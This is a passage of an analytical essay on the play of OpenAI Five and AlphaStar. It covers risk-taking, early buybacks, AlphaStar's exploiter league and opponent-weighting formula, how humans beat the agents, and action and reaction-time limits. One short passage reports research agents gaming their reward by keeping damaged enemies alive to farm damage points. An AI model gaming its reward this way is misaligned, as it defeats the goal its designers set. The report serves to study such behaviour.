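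Exact information is a plausible reason for the difference. Suppose an enemy has 200 health left and a wounded hero has a spell that will do 210 damage after the enemy's resistance (the numbers are invented). A person who remembers the damage as "about 200" can't rely on the kill and may be right to retreat. OpenAI Five received the health and resistance of every visible hero at each decision, so it could learn that the spell was enough. In a Reddit question-and-answer session opened after the OG match by an OpenAI developer with the username nadipity, one player complained that calculating damage so exactly was "out-mathing" people rather than outplaying them. This is a reasonable objection to the contest, and it also suggests that the attacks were less risky than they looked.

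OpenAI's one-on-one agent had made an error in the same kind of judgment in August 2017. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the agent as generally very good at judging who would win a fight. The professional Pajkatt beat it by luring it into attacking and then healing himself, partly with a magic wand, an item he had bought unusually early. The agent had never faced an early wand. The developers added Pajkatt's purchases to its training games.

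Two days later, a new version of the one-on-one agent began losing a lot of health in the first clash of each game. The developers considered going back to an older version, but the new one played excellently otherwise. They worked out that it was losing health to bait its opponents, which were copies of itself, into attacking.

With more self-play, the agent learned to counter the trap. In the meantime, the developers combined two versions, using Monday's for the first clash and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished twenty minutes before Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, arrived and lost to the combined agent 10–0. They never found out whether the bait would have worked on him. It had evolved against opponents that responded to weakness in one particular way, and it stopped being useful when those opponents changed.

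### Using abilities and items early

Some of the strongest abilities in Dota 2 have long cooldowns, meaning a hero must wait a long time before using them again. Human players tend to save these abilities for a better opportunity. OpenAI Five used them more freely and also used up other resources more quickly.

A player who saves an ability gives up chances to use it. If the cooldown is two minutes, a player who waits five minutes for the perfect moment could have used the ability three times. Using it now is a mistake only if a much better opportunity is likely to come up before it is ready again. People may wait too long because wasting a powerful spell is more embarrassing than missing a modest opportunity, though this is only a guess.

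Discounting probably explains little of the final agent's quick spending. With a horizon of 60 seconds, an opportunity two minutes away keeps only 14% of its weight, so an agent should use almost everything immediately. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, the same opportunity keeps 87%.

Some of this spending was unwise. During the loss to paiN, the agent cast powerful spells at odd times, sometimes with few or no enemies nearby. Some of its apparent eagerness to use items came from the hand-written shopping scripts. nadipity explained that the scripts bought the consumables, the items that disappear after use. When the courier delivered an item a hero didn't need, the hero would often use it immediately to make room, especially if its inventory was full.

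### Buying back early

A player can spend gold to revive a dead hero at once, which is called a buyback, but the hero can't use it again for some time. Human teams usually save the gold and the buyback for late in the game, when heroes stay dead longer and a team can lose its base after losing one fight. Mein-MMO's *The champions of DOTA 2 have no chance against the AI* reported that players usually consider an early buyback a beginner's mistake.

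OpenAI Five bought heroes back early against OG. gwern noted that commentators described constant, intense attacks and immediate buybacks to continue a fight. According to Player.One, Brockman was not surprised, because he thought AI generally favours short-term gains while human teams plan for the long term. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* cited The Verge's view that the agent thrived on aggressive and unconventional methods, such as early revivals, and added that it tended to prefer short-term strategies.

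The agent had learned this behavior. A script controlled buyback until December 2018, when the developers began handing the decision to the network. When they first tried this in one step, the network used buyback worse than the script had. Heroes on both sides misused it, and the agent started adapting its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. So the developers slowly raised the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback, from none to all. Whenever the agent's skill rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

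The machine-learning researcher Irpan wrote in a personal blog post about the match that the early buybacks might have had a value that people had missed, or that the agent might have been "just playing weird" and won anyway.

There is a good case that this spending showed insight. If a hero returns during a fight, the team may win a fight it would have lost and take a tower, while the same gold spent on an item would help more slowly. An agent that attacks as constantly as OpenAI Five did also gains more from getting a hero back quickly. Experts had previously underrated the faster style of OpenAI's one-on-one agent. Blitz said that agent had changed how people thought about one-on-one games, and that everyone had adapted to its pace.

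The first reason to think the agent's use of buyback was odd is its reward. The agent kept its points for earning gold after it spent the gold, so it lost no points immediately when it bought back a hero, and the revived hero could start earning points right away. Having fewer items hurt the agent later, but delayed effects are harder to learn. The skill ratings that guided the handover of buyback to the agent don't settle whether this use was odd, because they came from games against other versions of the agent, which may have fought in much the same way. The agent's rating curve bends at about the time it took control of buyback, but the developers also moved to a major new version of the game six days later.

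Winning against OG doesn't settle the question either, since a team that wins most of its fights can waste some gold and still win the game. A direct test would forbid buybacks in, say, the first 15 minutes and measure how many more games the agent lost, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Divine Rapier

Rerun had trouble with Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies. Scripts chose the agent's purchases, so the trouble probably had more to do with learning to fight while someone was carrying the item than with reckless spending.

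The developers had added the item to the original run in November 2018. Team spirit was already 1 by then, so a hero's own reward was the same whichever teammate picked up the item and profited from it. Rerun's team spirit never rose above 0.8. This difference may explain why the original agent coped with the item, although enemies could still pick it up in either run.

### The first game against OG

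WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose unusual heroes to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed trouble with early ambushes and randomness. But the agent's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG picked its first hero, and rose further after the next two.

According to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019), OpenAI Five made the first kill within ten seconds and within minutes estimated its chance of winning at 80%. The estimate dropped about five minutes in, when it unexpectedly lost three heroes in close succession. The game then stayed close, and after 18 minutes OG led 19 to 16 in kills.

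Around then, the agent made the three kills in a row that raised its estimate to 95%. One of its developers later said in nadipity's session that the game had looked even to most of the team. OpenAI Five soon won another team fight and pushed into OG's base, though it needed about 20 more minutes to finish. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG said afterwards that he had thought his team had the first game "for sure".

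The estimate turned out to be right. When Berner and colleagues gave a recording of the game to successive versions of Rerun, the versions' estimates gradually converged on those of the agent that had played it, so the assessment was not a quirk of one network. But both agents had learned from self-play, and a position with a 95% chance of winning against a copy of OpenAI Five might be less secure against people. OpenAI Five's estimates at The International had also been favorable during much of two games that it lost.

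The agent responded differently to defenders during two tower attacks in the same game. In one, two of its heroes were attacking a tower in the bottom lane when OG's heroes arrived and chased them off. The agent's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. In the other, all five heroes were attacking a tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few defenders appeared, and most of the agent's heroes left the tower and chased them a fair distance. The retreat looks like ordinary caution. The chase fits the agent's older habit of seeking fights, but it is harder to judge without knowing what the agent expected to gain.

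OpenAI Five seemed calmer at the start of the second game but soon began to pick off OG's heroes. According to gwern, OG was losing towers within about ten minutes. The game ended in 21 minutes, and N0tail called it "rough".

The match left the agent's old weakness largely untested because, as gwern pointed out, OG never put it far enough behind to show whether it could recover. A Reddit user in the same discussion argued that the restricted choice of heroes had removed the usual answer to early group attacks, which is split-pushing. In split-pushing, fast-moving heroes avoid the enemy group and attack undefended buildings elsewhere on the map. The 17 available heroes didn't include the ones best suited to this. N0tail believed OG would win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play fifty.

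### How people beat it in the Arena

OpenAI Five lost 42 of the 7,257 games it played in its public trial, called the Arena. Its win rate was 99.4%, or 99.0% without the games that the human side abandoned. The lower figure slightly understates the agent's strength, since people mostly abandoned games they were losing.

The first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Most of the 115 players who won were from the game's highest rank. The esports site ONE Esports identifies the first winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to the agent's 24. So professionals, at least, could beat OpenAI Five in open combat.

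One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human victories, by spreading out across the lanes, attacking buildings and avoiding team fights. Its players also killed the agent's creeps before they could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent's five heroes could do little harm without creeps. The players used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to escape ambushes and to get away after attacking buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for the purpose, and the agent was slow to defend it.

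Most of this plan targets the agent's habit of grouping up and looking for a fight. The earliest versions fell behind when opponents avoided them, and ten months of training had evidently not fully removed this weakness. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord for four days, and the agent could not adapt because OpenAI had switched off its learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports. Even so, the plan was hard to carry out, and very few teams won more than once. Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed opponents. He also admitted that the agent's scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

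## AlphaStar: rushes, risky engagements and the training league

People found many of OpenAI Five's weaknesses only after its training had ended. In AlphaStar's later league, exploiters looked for weaknesses while the other agents were still learning. An obvious way for an exploiter to win is an early all-in, an attack that sacrifices so much of the economy that the attacker will probably lose if it fails. But AlphaStar's reputation for taking risky fights comes mostly from eleven games played by the January 2019 version, before the league took its final form.

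### Ten wins against professionals

AlphaStar played TLO on 12 December 2018 and MaNa a week later, and won all five games against each. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts eleven different agents across these ten games and a later live game. The professionals met a new opponent every time, so they had little chance to use what they had learned from the previous game. DeepMind had drawn the agents from the mixture of players that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit.

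AlphaStar's play against TLO looked odd to people who knew the game. PCGamesN lists repeated attacks up ramps, a failure to wall off the base early, far more workers than usual, and strange armies, such as one with masses of Disruptors, which fire slow, very destructive balls of energy. Ramps put attackers at a disadvantage because units at the bottom usually can't see what is at the top, and they have to climb in a narrow column while the defenders shoot at whichever comes first.

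DeepMind's choice of rewards may partly explain the Disruptor army, which looked like a bold experiment. In January, DeepMind gave some agents private goals, such as winning while building more of a particular unit. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, later said that one agent earned double the reward for a win if it had built at least one Disruptor.

The best-known fight came in the fourth game against MaNa. He had an army of Immortals, heavily armoured walkers that normally destroy Stalkers, the lighter walkers AlphaStar had massed. AlphaStar attacked from three sides at once and used Blink, a short teleport, to pull damaged Stalkers out of range before they died. It won a fight that most players would have avoided. Korzekwa thinks seeing the whole map at once made this kind of attack easier. The main dispute about the matches became whether any human could have controlled the Stalkers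 so well.

MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar had won every fight in which the two sides had similar numbers. He also said that he had misread its attacks. When he saw many Gateways, the buildings that produce basic Protoss soldiers, and hardly any advanced technology, he expected to lose within a minute and spent too much on defence. He later concluded that AlphaStar had never fully committed to an attack and had always kept an economy to fall back on, which would mean that these attacks were not all-ins.

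The fifth game came closest to a rush. The agent placed production buildings near MaNa's base, which players call a proxy, and its attack seems to have surprised him.

Here is how the moves that looked reckless or wasteful turned out:

| Move | Why people usually avoid it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking up ramps | The attackers arrive a few at a time and can't see ahead | AlphaStar won anyway, but TLO thought that temporary barriers called force fields would punish it |
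| Leaving the base without a wall | An early attack can run straight in | TLO lost all five games |
| Building many extra workers | The money could have paid for soldiers | MaNa copied it in the live game and thought it worked well |
| Fighting Immortals with Stalkers | Immortals are built to beat them | It won in December and lost in January |
| Building a proxy | The attacker falls behind if the defender finds it in time | It won the one game described above |

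As with OpenAI Five's early buybacks, winning a game is weak evidence that any single move in it was good. The evidence for a real discovery is strongest for the extra workers, because MaNa, a professional, tried the idea himself, though he said he had not yet tested it against very good Protoss players.

### How MaNa won the live game

On 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, against a prototype that had to use the in-game camera and had trained for only seven days. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* reports that AlphaStar started better but then made blunders that MaNa exploited. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news item on a StarCraft fan site, MaNa beat AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers with careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals.

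MaNa gained the time to build that army by harassing AlphaStar's base. He loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at the edge of the base. When AlphaStar brought its whole army home, MaNa picked the Immortals up and flew off, then came back once the army had left. A few Phoenixes, which can shoot down flying units, would probably have stopped the drops, but the agent kept building Oracles, which can't attack anything in the air.

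AlphaStar's first public defeat came from too much caution. It had the larger army for part of the game and could have left a few units to defend its base while the rest attacked. Instead, it repeatedly sent its whole army against a small threat and missed the better time to fight.

Korzekwa considers three explanations: the camera made the game harder to follow, the agent had trained too little, or all the agents had shared this flaw and MaNa only found it in his sixth game. He favours the first two. The prototype had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents had lost 94% of their league games against the ones that beat MaNa. The prototype also seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map.

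Some evidence also supports a shared flaw. After watching the replays, TLO said that the agents often pulled back a large part of their force to deal with a little harassment. David Silver, another leader of the project, thought that MaNa had found a weakness but couldn't say what had caused it. One game isn't enough to distinguish between the three explanations, because DeepMind changed the camera, the training time and the agent at once.

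### Early rushes in the January league

Rushes were common early in the January training. Some agents built Photon Cannons, defensive towers, right beside the enemy's base. Others hurried to produce Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that can wreck a base if the opponent can't detect them. Both plans depend on an unprepared opponent. DeepMind calls them risky and reports that they fell out of use in the league as training went on and new agents learned to beat the old strategies.

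Later agents preferred strategies such as building extra workers, or sacrificing two Oracles to kill enemy workers and disrupt the opponent's economy. The sacrifice still meant losing expensive units on purpose, but it left the agent's own economy and the rest of its army intact, whereas a failed cannon rush often loses the game.

This description from DeepMind itself is the most direct evidence that training reduced AlphaStar's risk-taking. The accompanying charts show which units the agents built over the 14 days, but not how often the agents rushed, how early they attacked or how often those attacks failed.

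### How the October league worked

For the October version, DeepMind replaced the private goals with a fixed set of roles. It compares the agents in the exploiter roles to friends who help a player train by playing whatever exposes that player's mistakes, rather than trying to become good against everybody.

Training began with twelve agents, all of which had learned to imitate human games. From time to time, the program saved a frozen copy of an agent, which stayed in the league as an opponent but learned nothing more. By the end, the league held almost 900 of these players. Vinyals and colleagues gave the three roles different opponents and different rules for saving and resetting:

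| Role | Opponents | When the program saves a copy | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (one per race) | the current main agents, 35%; all past players, 50%; old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters, 15% | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiters (one per race) | the current main agents, or older copies of them if the exploiter is losing badly | when it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time |
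| League exploiters (two per race) | all past players | when it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Suppose the main Protoss agent has stopped building anything that can detect invisible units. A main exploiter discovers a Dark Templar rush by chance and soon wins most of its games with it. The program freezes a copy of the exploiter, adds the copy to the league and resets the exploiter to its starting point to search for another strategy. The main agent keeps playing the frozen copy and loses to it until it learns to build detectors again.

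League exploiters look for a strategy that no player in the league can handle. Main exploiters don't train against them, so league exploiters can have glaring weaknesses. These weaknesses do no harm because only the main agents go on to play people.

### Why an exploiter would attack early

A main exploiter is rewarded only for beating the main agents. An all-in attack might, for example, win 75% of the time against the current main agents because they scout badly, but only 20% of the time against players who scout well. The exploiter succeeds completely with this attack, since a 75% win rate is enough to enter the league, even though the same attack may be a terrible plan for an agent that has to face everyone.

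The exploiter also has a deadline of 4 billion steps, which took roughly a day because the program processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent. A main agent had 44 days. In one day, an exploiter can much more easily improve a short attack, with few decisions to get right, than learn a better way of playing a twenty-minute game against an opponent that has been training for weeks. It also doesn't have to invent a rush, because it starts out imitating human players, who sometimes rush.

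Other evidence suggests that learning agents tend toward early attacks unless something prevents it. Vinyals said in January 2019 that starting training from human games had so far been the only way to keep the agents from gravitating to worker rushes and all-ins. In Tencent's reconstruction of AlphaStar, even the main agent settled on early Zerg attacks.

The argument above gives a reason to expect many exploiters to rush, but the published results don't confirm it. Vinyals and colleagues didn't count how many did. They report that exploiters quickly found specialist strategies, which were "not necessarily robust", and tried new unit combinations much faster than the main agents did. Some of these strategies may have relied on unusual late-game armies.

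### How the league chose opponents

A rush is useful for training only if the main agent faces it often enough to learn to counter it. In the simplest scheme, an agent plays all past players equally often. In a league with hundreds of players, it would then play hundreds of easy games for each game against a single dangerous rush.

AlphaStar's league weighted the choice instead. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets the weight

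(1 − x)^p,

where p is a positive number that controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. The program divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the share of games. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero and drops out.

With p = 2 and three opponents, the shares are:

| Chance of beating the opponent | Weight | Share of these games | Share if all were equal |
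|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 33% |

If the opponent in the bottom row is a rush, the agent plays most of these games against it. Once the agent beats the rush 90% of the time, it faces that opponent in about 4% of games and the evenly matched opponent in nearly all the others.

The effect is larger in a big league. Suppose the agent beats each of 99 opponents 90% of the time, but beats one rushing opponent only 20% of the time. The rushing opponent would appear in 1% of the games if all opponents were equally likely to be chosen, but it appears in 39% under the weighted rule, because 0.64 / (0.64 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.39.

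An agent can also learn too little from very hard opponents, because losing every game doesn't show it which actions work better. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the program therefore weighted opponents by x(1 − x), which is highest for opponents of equal strength. In the example above, this weighting would give the even opponent half of the games and the rush 32%.

Vinyals and colleagues compare the (1 − x)^p rule to maximising the worst result instead of the average. In an invented example, a greedy plan wins 95% of games against nine opponents but only 10% against a tenth, which can counter it, while a solid plan wins 80% against all ten. The greedy plan has the better average, 86.5% to 80%. But under the rule, an agent following the greedy plan would play the tenth opponent in about 97% of these games and win only 12% overall, so training would push it toward the solid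 plan.

This pressure discourages any plan that an opponent can exploit, whether or not it is aggressive. A player who skips defences to build up the economy is as exposed as one who stakes everything on a rush. If many exploiters did rush, they would have beaten main agents that skipped defences and taught them to defend early. The same pressure would not have discouraged an early attack that no opponent could counter.

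### What the exploiters added

To see which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and 10 billion training steps. They added the two kinds of exploiter one at a time:

| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
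| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The right-hand column measures how well a league does against another league when each uses the mix of its players that is hardest to beat. A high figure means the league can counter the other's strategies and has few weaknesses of its own. This figure rose far more sharply than the rating, which fits the idea that exploiters mainly add variety and remove weaknesses.

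The ratings may somewhat overstate the benefit of training with exploiters. The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, along with 20 early main agents and a set of specially trained agents. A main agent that had trained with exploiters was therefore better prepared for part of the test. But the league was meant to provide that preparation, and people on a public server also play strange strategies.

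In another experiment, without exploiters, they compared ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted toward hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half plain self-play, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

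The right-hand column gives the agent's result against the earlier version it did worst against, averaged over training. Plain self-play produced an agent nearly as strong as the mixed scheme did, but at a typical point in training, some earlier version beat it more often than not. Such an agent may have forgotten how to stop a rush because its current opponent no longer uses one. The mixed scheme kept almost all the speed of self-play and got rid of most of the forgetting.

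In the full 44-day run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, even though they were repeatedly restarted. The main agents also improved against 17 test strategies they had not trained against, including a cannon rush and early flying units. Both results suggest that the main agents became harder to surprise. But the published figure combines all 17 strategies, so it doesn't show separate results for rushes.

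These experiments measured how well agents withstood other players' gambles, but none of the figures above measures how often the main agents gambled themselves.

### On the public server

The October version's 90 final games divide up as follows:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
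| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The Protoss agent was the strongest, but the samples for single match-ups are tiny. There is no similar table for aggression. Vinyals and colleagues published the replays, so anyone could measure when each agent first attacked and how many units it lost in that attack, but nobody seems to have published these measurements.

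The remaining evidence is the impressions of people who watched. Players on StarCraft forums thought that the Zerg agent relied heavily on attacks with Roaches, which are sturdy ground units, and Ravagers, the artillery units they can turn into. One complained that it could only do all-ins of this kind. Another described an attack launched from three bases, which would mean that the agent had built up a large economy first rather than rushing. For the Terran agent, viewers mentioned fast Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible and raid workers. The Protoss agent won the most and seems to have drawn the fewest comments about its style.

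The professionals DeepMind quotes stressed how unusual the agent was. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credited it with the speed of the best professionals but "strategies and a style that are entirely its own", which he attributed to the league. MaNa found its games compelling but could still spot weaknesses. TLO reportedly also described the later agent as more patient, which would fit his published remark about its skill at choosing when to fight. However, all three men had advised the project.

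Korzekwa gives a more critical outside view, based on replays from the summer of 2019. Players had shared these replays because they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. The suspected accounts won 90–95% of their games early on, but they sometimes blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy, or continued a plan that was clearly failing. Korzekwa compares these mistakes to the one that lost AlphaStar the live game in January.

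The bottleneck is the clearest case of a bad fight in this list. The agent seems to have pursued a target it could see without considering how the terrain would affect its army. A player who reviewed one long loss by the Terran agent saw a similar mistake. The Zerg player lured the agent into the same kind of trap several times, and it kept chasing. These agents sent their armies forward after small targets, whereas the January prototype had brought its army home to deal with a small threat. An opponent who noticed either habit could use it to control where AlphaStar's army went.

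Dutch streamer Lowko beat one of the suspected agents. Near the end, with the game clearly lost, the agent lifted its buildings into the air, as Terran players can, and dropped workers into Lowko's base to fight. Flying buildings away can delay defeat. People usually concede at that point, but AlphaStar's undiscounted reward gave it no incentive to concede.

Splitting the agent's attention also still worked. In a statement that Vinyals and colleagues published with their results, TLO said that the version with a camera "doesn't always catch everything" when he attacked in several places. He meant this as praise for the fairness of the contest, but MaNa had won by exploiting the same weakness.

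Players had little chance to use such knowledge systematically. DeepMind stopped its midpoint test early because players had identified the agent after 50 games. It then spread the final games over several accounts so that players would not recognize the agent.

In November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, a convention run by StarCraft's maker, could knowingly play against AlphaStar. *Take That, Humans!*, a report in a machine-learning newsletter, describes them standing in line "to get walloped". Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the world's best players, reportedly lost four games out of five there, though he was using the organisers' equipment and couldn't set up his usual keys. Accounts of the match disagree even about which races were played, so it adds little to the evidence from the server games about AlphaStar's style.

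### Later agents and the search for weaknesses

Research on StarCraft II agents continued after DeepMind moved on. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, a reading list on gwern's website, lists work ranging from other league-trained agents in 2020 to language models that play the game from written summaries. None of this work seems to have measured how early its agents attacked or how often they took fights they should have avoided.

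A simple version of that test could use StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which come in five styles. One rushes, one attacks at chosen moments, and the others favour the economy, advanced technology or aircraft. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) lists these styles in describing experiments with a language-model player. Separate win rates against each style would show whether an agent can survive early pressure, though these opponents are far weaker than a trained exploiter.

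A later group of agents behaved in a way that might have looked like mercy to a viewer who didn't know how they were rewarded. Mikayel Samvelyan recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) how his team trained agents in 2019 to fight small StarCraft II battles and gave them points for the damage they did. Protoss units have shields that grow back. The agents learned to hurt these units, leave them alive while the shields recovered and then hurt them again, because a dead enemy would earn them no more points.

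Recent work on exploitability in other settings makes league training look less robust. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested agents for competitive Pokémon, a game in which two players choose their moves in secret. It trained an exploiter against the strongest agent in each of four set-ups. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, these started from a policy that imitated people. After 3 million steps, every exploiter won about 100% of its games. The best agent also won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong human players adapted and beat it after enough consecutive games.

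*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran the same kind of test in a two-sided contest, on agents trained by several methods. Exploiters beat the league-trained agents 94% of the time from either side. They beat agents trained without a league 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other, so league training made hardly any difference against exploiters.

Both results come from matching a frozen agent against an opponent with plenty of time to study it, and AlphaStar's final version never publicly faced such an opponent. Its main exploiters had about a day before each reset, and its human opponents usually had one game. AlphaStar had a far larger league and far more training than the agents in those results, so neither result carries over to it directly. Outside researchers can't train an exploiter against it to see how it would do, because DeepMind published the replays and an outline of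 the training program but not the trained agent.

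## The limits on speed and reaction time, and how they were enforced

The best StarCraft programs before AlphaStar relied on abilities that no person has. Vinyals and colleagues mention programs that issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the entire map at once, but still had not beaten strong casual players. OpenAI and DeepMind slowed their agents down in different ways. OpenAI Five exchanged data with the game only once every few frames, while separate software capped AlphaStar's actions.

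### OpenAI Five: one action every four frames

Dota 2 updates its world 30 times a second, in frames of 33.3 milliseconds each. A program could in theory submit an action on every frame, but OpenAI Five acts only on every fourth. Each hero therefore gets at most 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute. Because the agent can't act on the frames in between, no software has to count or discard extra actions.

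OpenAI Five's action limit applies to each hero separately. The five heroes can take 37.5 actions a second in total, but unused actions from a hero who is walking home can't be transferred to a teammate in a fight. Human teams have the same restriction because each player controls one hero.

Berner and colleagues also let the network choose which of the next four frames its action would take effect on, so in principle it could have timed its moves to the exact frame. The agent never learned to use this option, and it did better when its actions always took effect on the first of the four.

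### Where the reaction time comes from

OpenAI Five's reaction time is the delay before the network receives information about an event plus the delay before its resulting action takes effect. For example, if frames 1 to 4 form one group, the network receives the whole group at the end of frame 4 and chooses an action while the game runs through frames 5 to 8. The action takes effect on frame 9.

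| Frame on which something unexpected happens | Frames until the first possible response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 267 ms |
| 2 | 7 | 233 ms |
| 3 | 6 | 200 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 167 ms |

An event is equally likely to fall on any of the four frames, so OpenAI Five's average reaction time is 6.5 frames, or 217 ms. Berner and colleagues compare this with a human reaction time of 250 ms, measured in controlled experiments, and think people probably react more slowly during a game of Dota. A person's reaction time also varies with attention and tiredness, while OpenAI Five's stays within the same 100 ms range.

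The agent reacted faster when OpenAI introduced it in June 2018. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, Greg Brockman compared the arrangement to playing with closed eyes and opening them every four frames. He calculated that the agent would see an event 0 to 3 frames after it happened, or 1.5 on average, and could respond on the next frame, giving an average reaction time of 2.5 frames, or about 82.5 ms.

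In July, OpenAI announced that it had raised the reaction time from 80 to 200 ms for the match on 5 August. The increase appears to come from the four frames that the game now runs while the network computes, because the final average of 6.5 frames is exactly four frames longer than Brockman's figure of 2.5.

This delay also saved money. If the game had to stop until the network answered, the game's processors would sit idle during each decision, and the network's processors would sit idle while the game caught up. Running both at once keeps them busy but makes the response later. Acting on every fourth frame also saves computation, because the network makes a quarter as many decisions per game. Berner and colleagues say they skipped frames both to run games faster and to bring reactions closer to the human scale. Because these limits made training cheaper, it is hard to say how much slowness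 OpenAI would have accepted for fairness alone.

The delay is measured in game frames, so it doesn't depend on how fast the computers are. Training games ran at about half normal speed, and the game waited if an action was not ready. The agent therefore learned to play with the delay, and could learn, for example, to retreat a little before it became urgent.

### What OpenAI Five could see

OpenAI did not limit the agent's attention. At every step the network received about 16,000 values describing everything its team was allowed to see, including the position and health of each visible unit. A human player can get the same information only by moving the view around the map and clicking on units. OpenAI Five could therefore respond to an ambush in a far corner of the map as quickly as to an attack on the hero it was controlling, while a person would first have to notice the ambush.

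OpenAI Five could not see the parts of the map hidden by fog. OpenAI at first gathered its data through the game's own tools for writing bots, which returned no data about hidden areas. Berner and colleagues valued this because it protected against accidental cheating. They also note that the data left out a few minor details that human players can learn.

OpenAI had two reasons for not making the agent look at a screen. It wanted to study planning and decisions rather than vision, and drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. It acknowledges the differences from human play but doesn't believe they significantly biased the comparison. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a similar argument to The Register, saying that map awareness is a basic skill for human players, who have a small overview map and keys for jumping to their units.

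### AlphaStar in January 2019: four caps at once

DeepMind limited the first public version of AlphaStar by counting its actions over four lengths of time. The developers gave the figures in a question-and-answer session on Reddit after the matches against TLO and MaNa became public, and said that they had consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's maker. They stated the caps as rates per minute, which makes the shortest one easy to misread. Here is what each cap allows:

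| Period | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

If the agent issued more actions than its allowance, the program dropped the extra ones, so an order to retreat given after the allowance ran out would have had no effect.

The limits over longer periods keep the average rate of actions down, while those over shorter periods leave room for bursts. An agent could take up to 50 actions in five seconds and 100 in fifteen, so it could act ten times a second for ten seconds if it then did nothing for the next five. A decisive fight can be over in ten seconds. An average over the whole game would hardly show such a burst, so the limits over short periods matter most in the dispute over whether AlphaStar won by superhuman control.

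Viewers sometimes saw higher numbers than these on screen. The developers explained that the game's APM counter gives some actions extra weight, while their caps counted each action once.

### AlphaStar in October 2019: 22 actions in five seconds

DeepMind announced stronger limits on how often the later version of AlphaStar could act. Vinyals and colleagues describe the limit as at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. A monitoring layer between the network and the game enforces it. Because this layer is outside the network, training can't loosen the limit, and the network can only learn to make good use of the actions it allows.

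The later limit mainly restricted short bursts. It allowed 22 actions in five seconds, down 56% from the 50 allowed in the January version. Over a full minute, the allowance fell by only 12%, from 300 actions to 264. The figures are only roughly comparable because the later rule ignores duplicate actions.

The limit restricts AlphaStar more in risky fights that depend on rescuing units one by one than in a simple charge. One action can direct any subset of its units, so sending 20 Stalkers forward together takes a single action. Pulling each of the 20 back when it is about to die takes 20 actions, which leaves two in the five-second allowance for everything else, including the economy at home. Vinyals and colleagues call this an "action economy".

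### The camera

The October version's camera interface still gave the agent an overview of the map and a list of all the units it could observe. However, it hid some details of enemy units outside the camera view, and the agent could take certain actions, such as placing a building, only inside the view. The agent had to use an action to move the camera.

AlphaStar's interface still differed from a screen and mouse. It chose its targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the map. This made it less precise than a person with a mouse inside the camera view, but more precise outside it, where a person can only click on the small overview map. It could also select any group of its units anywhere, while people have to assign units to numbered groups in advance or find them on the screen. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent didn't seem to exploit these extra abilities, and they attribute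 this to the human prior, AlphaStar's bias toward human habits.

### AlphaStar's two delays

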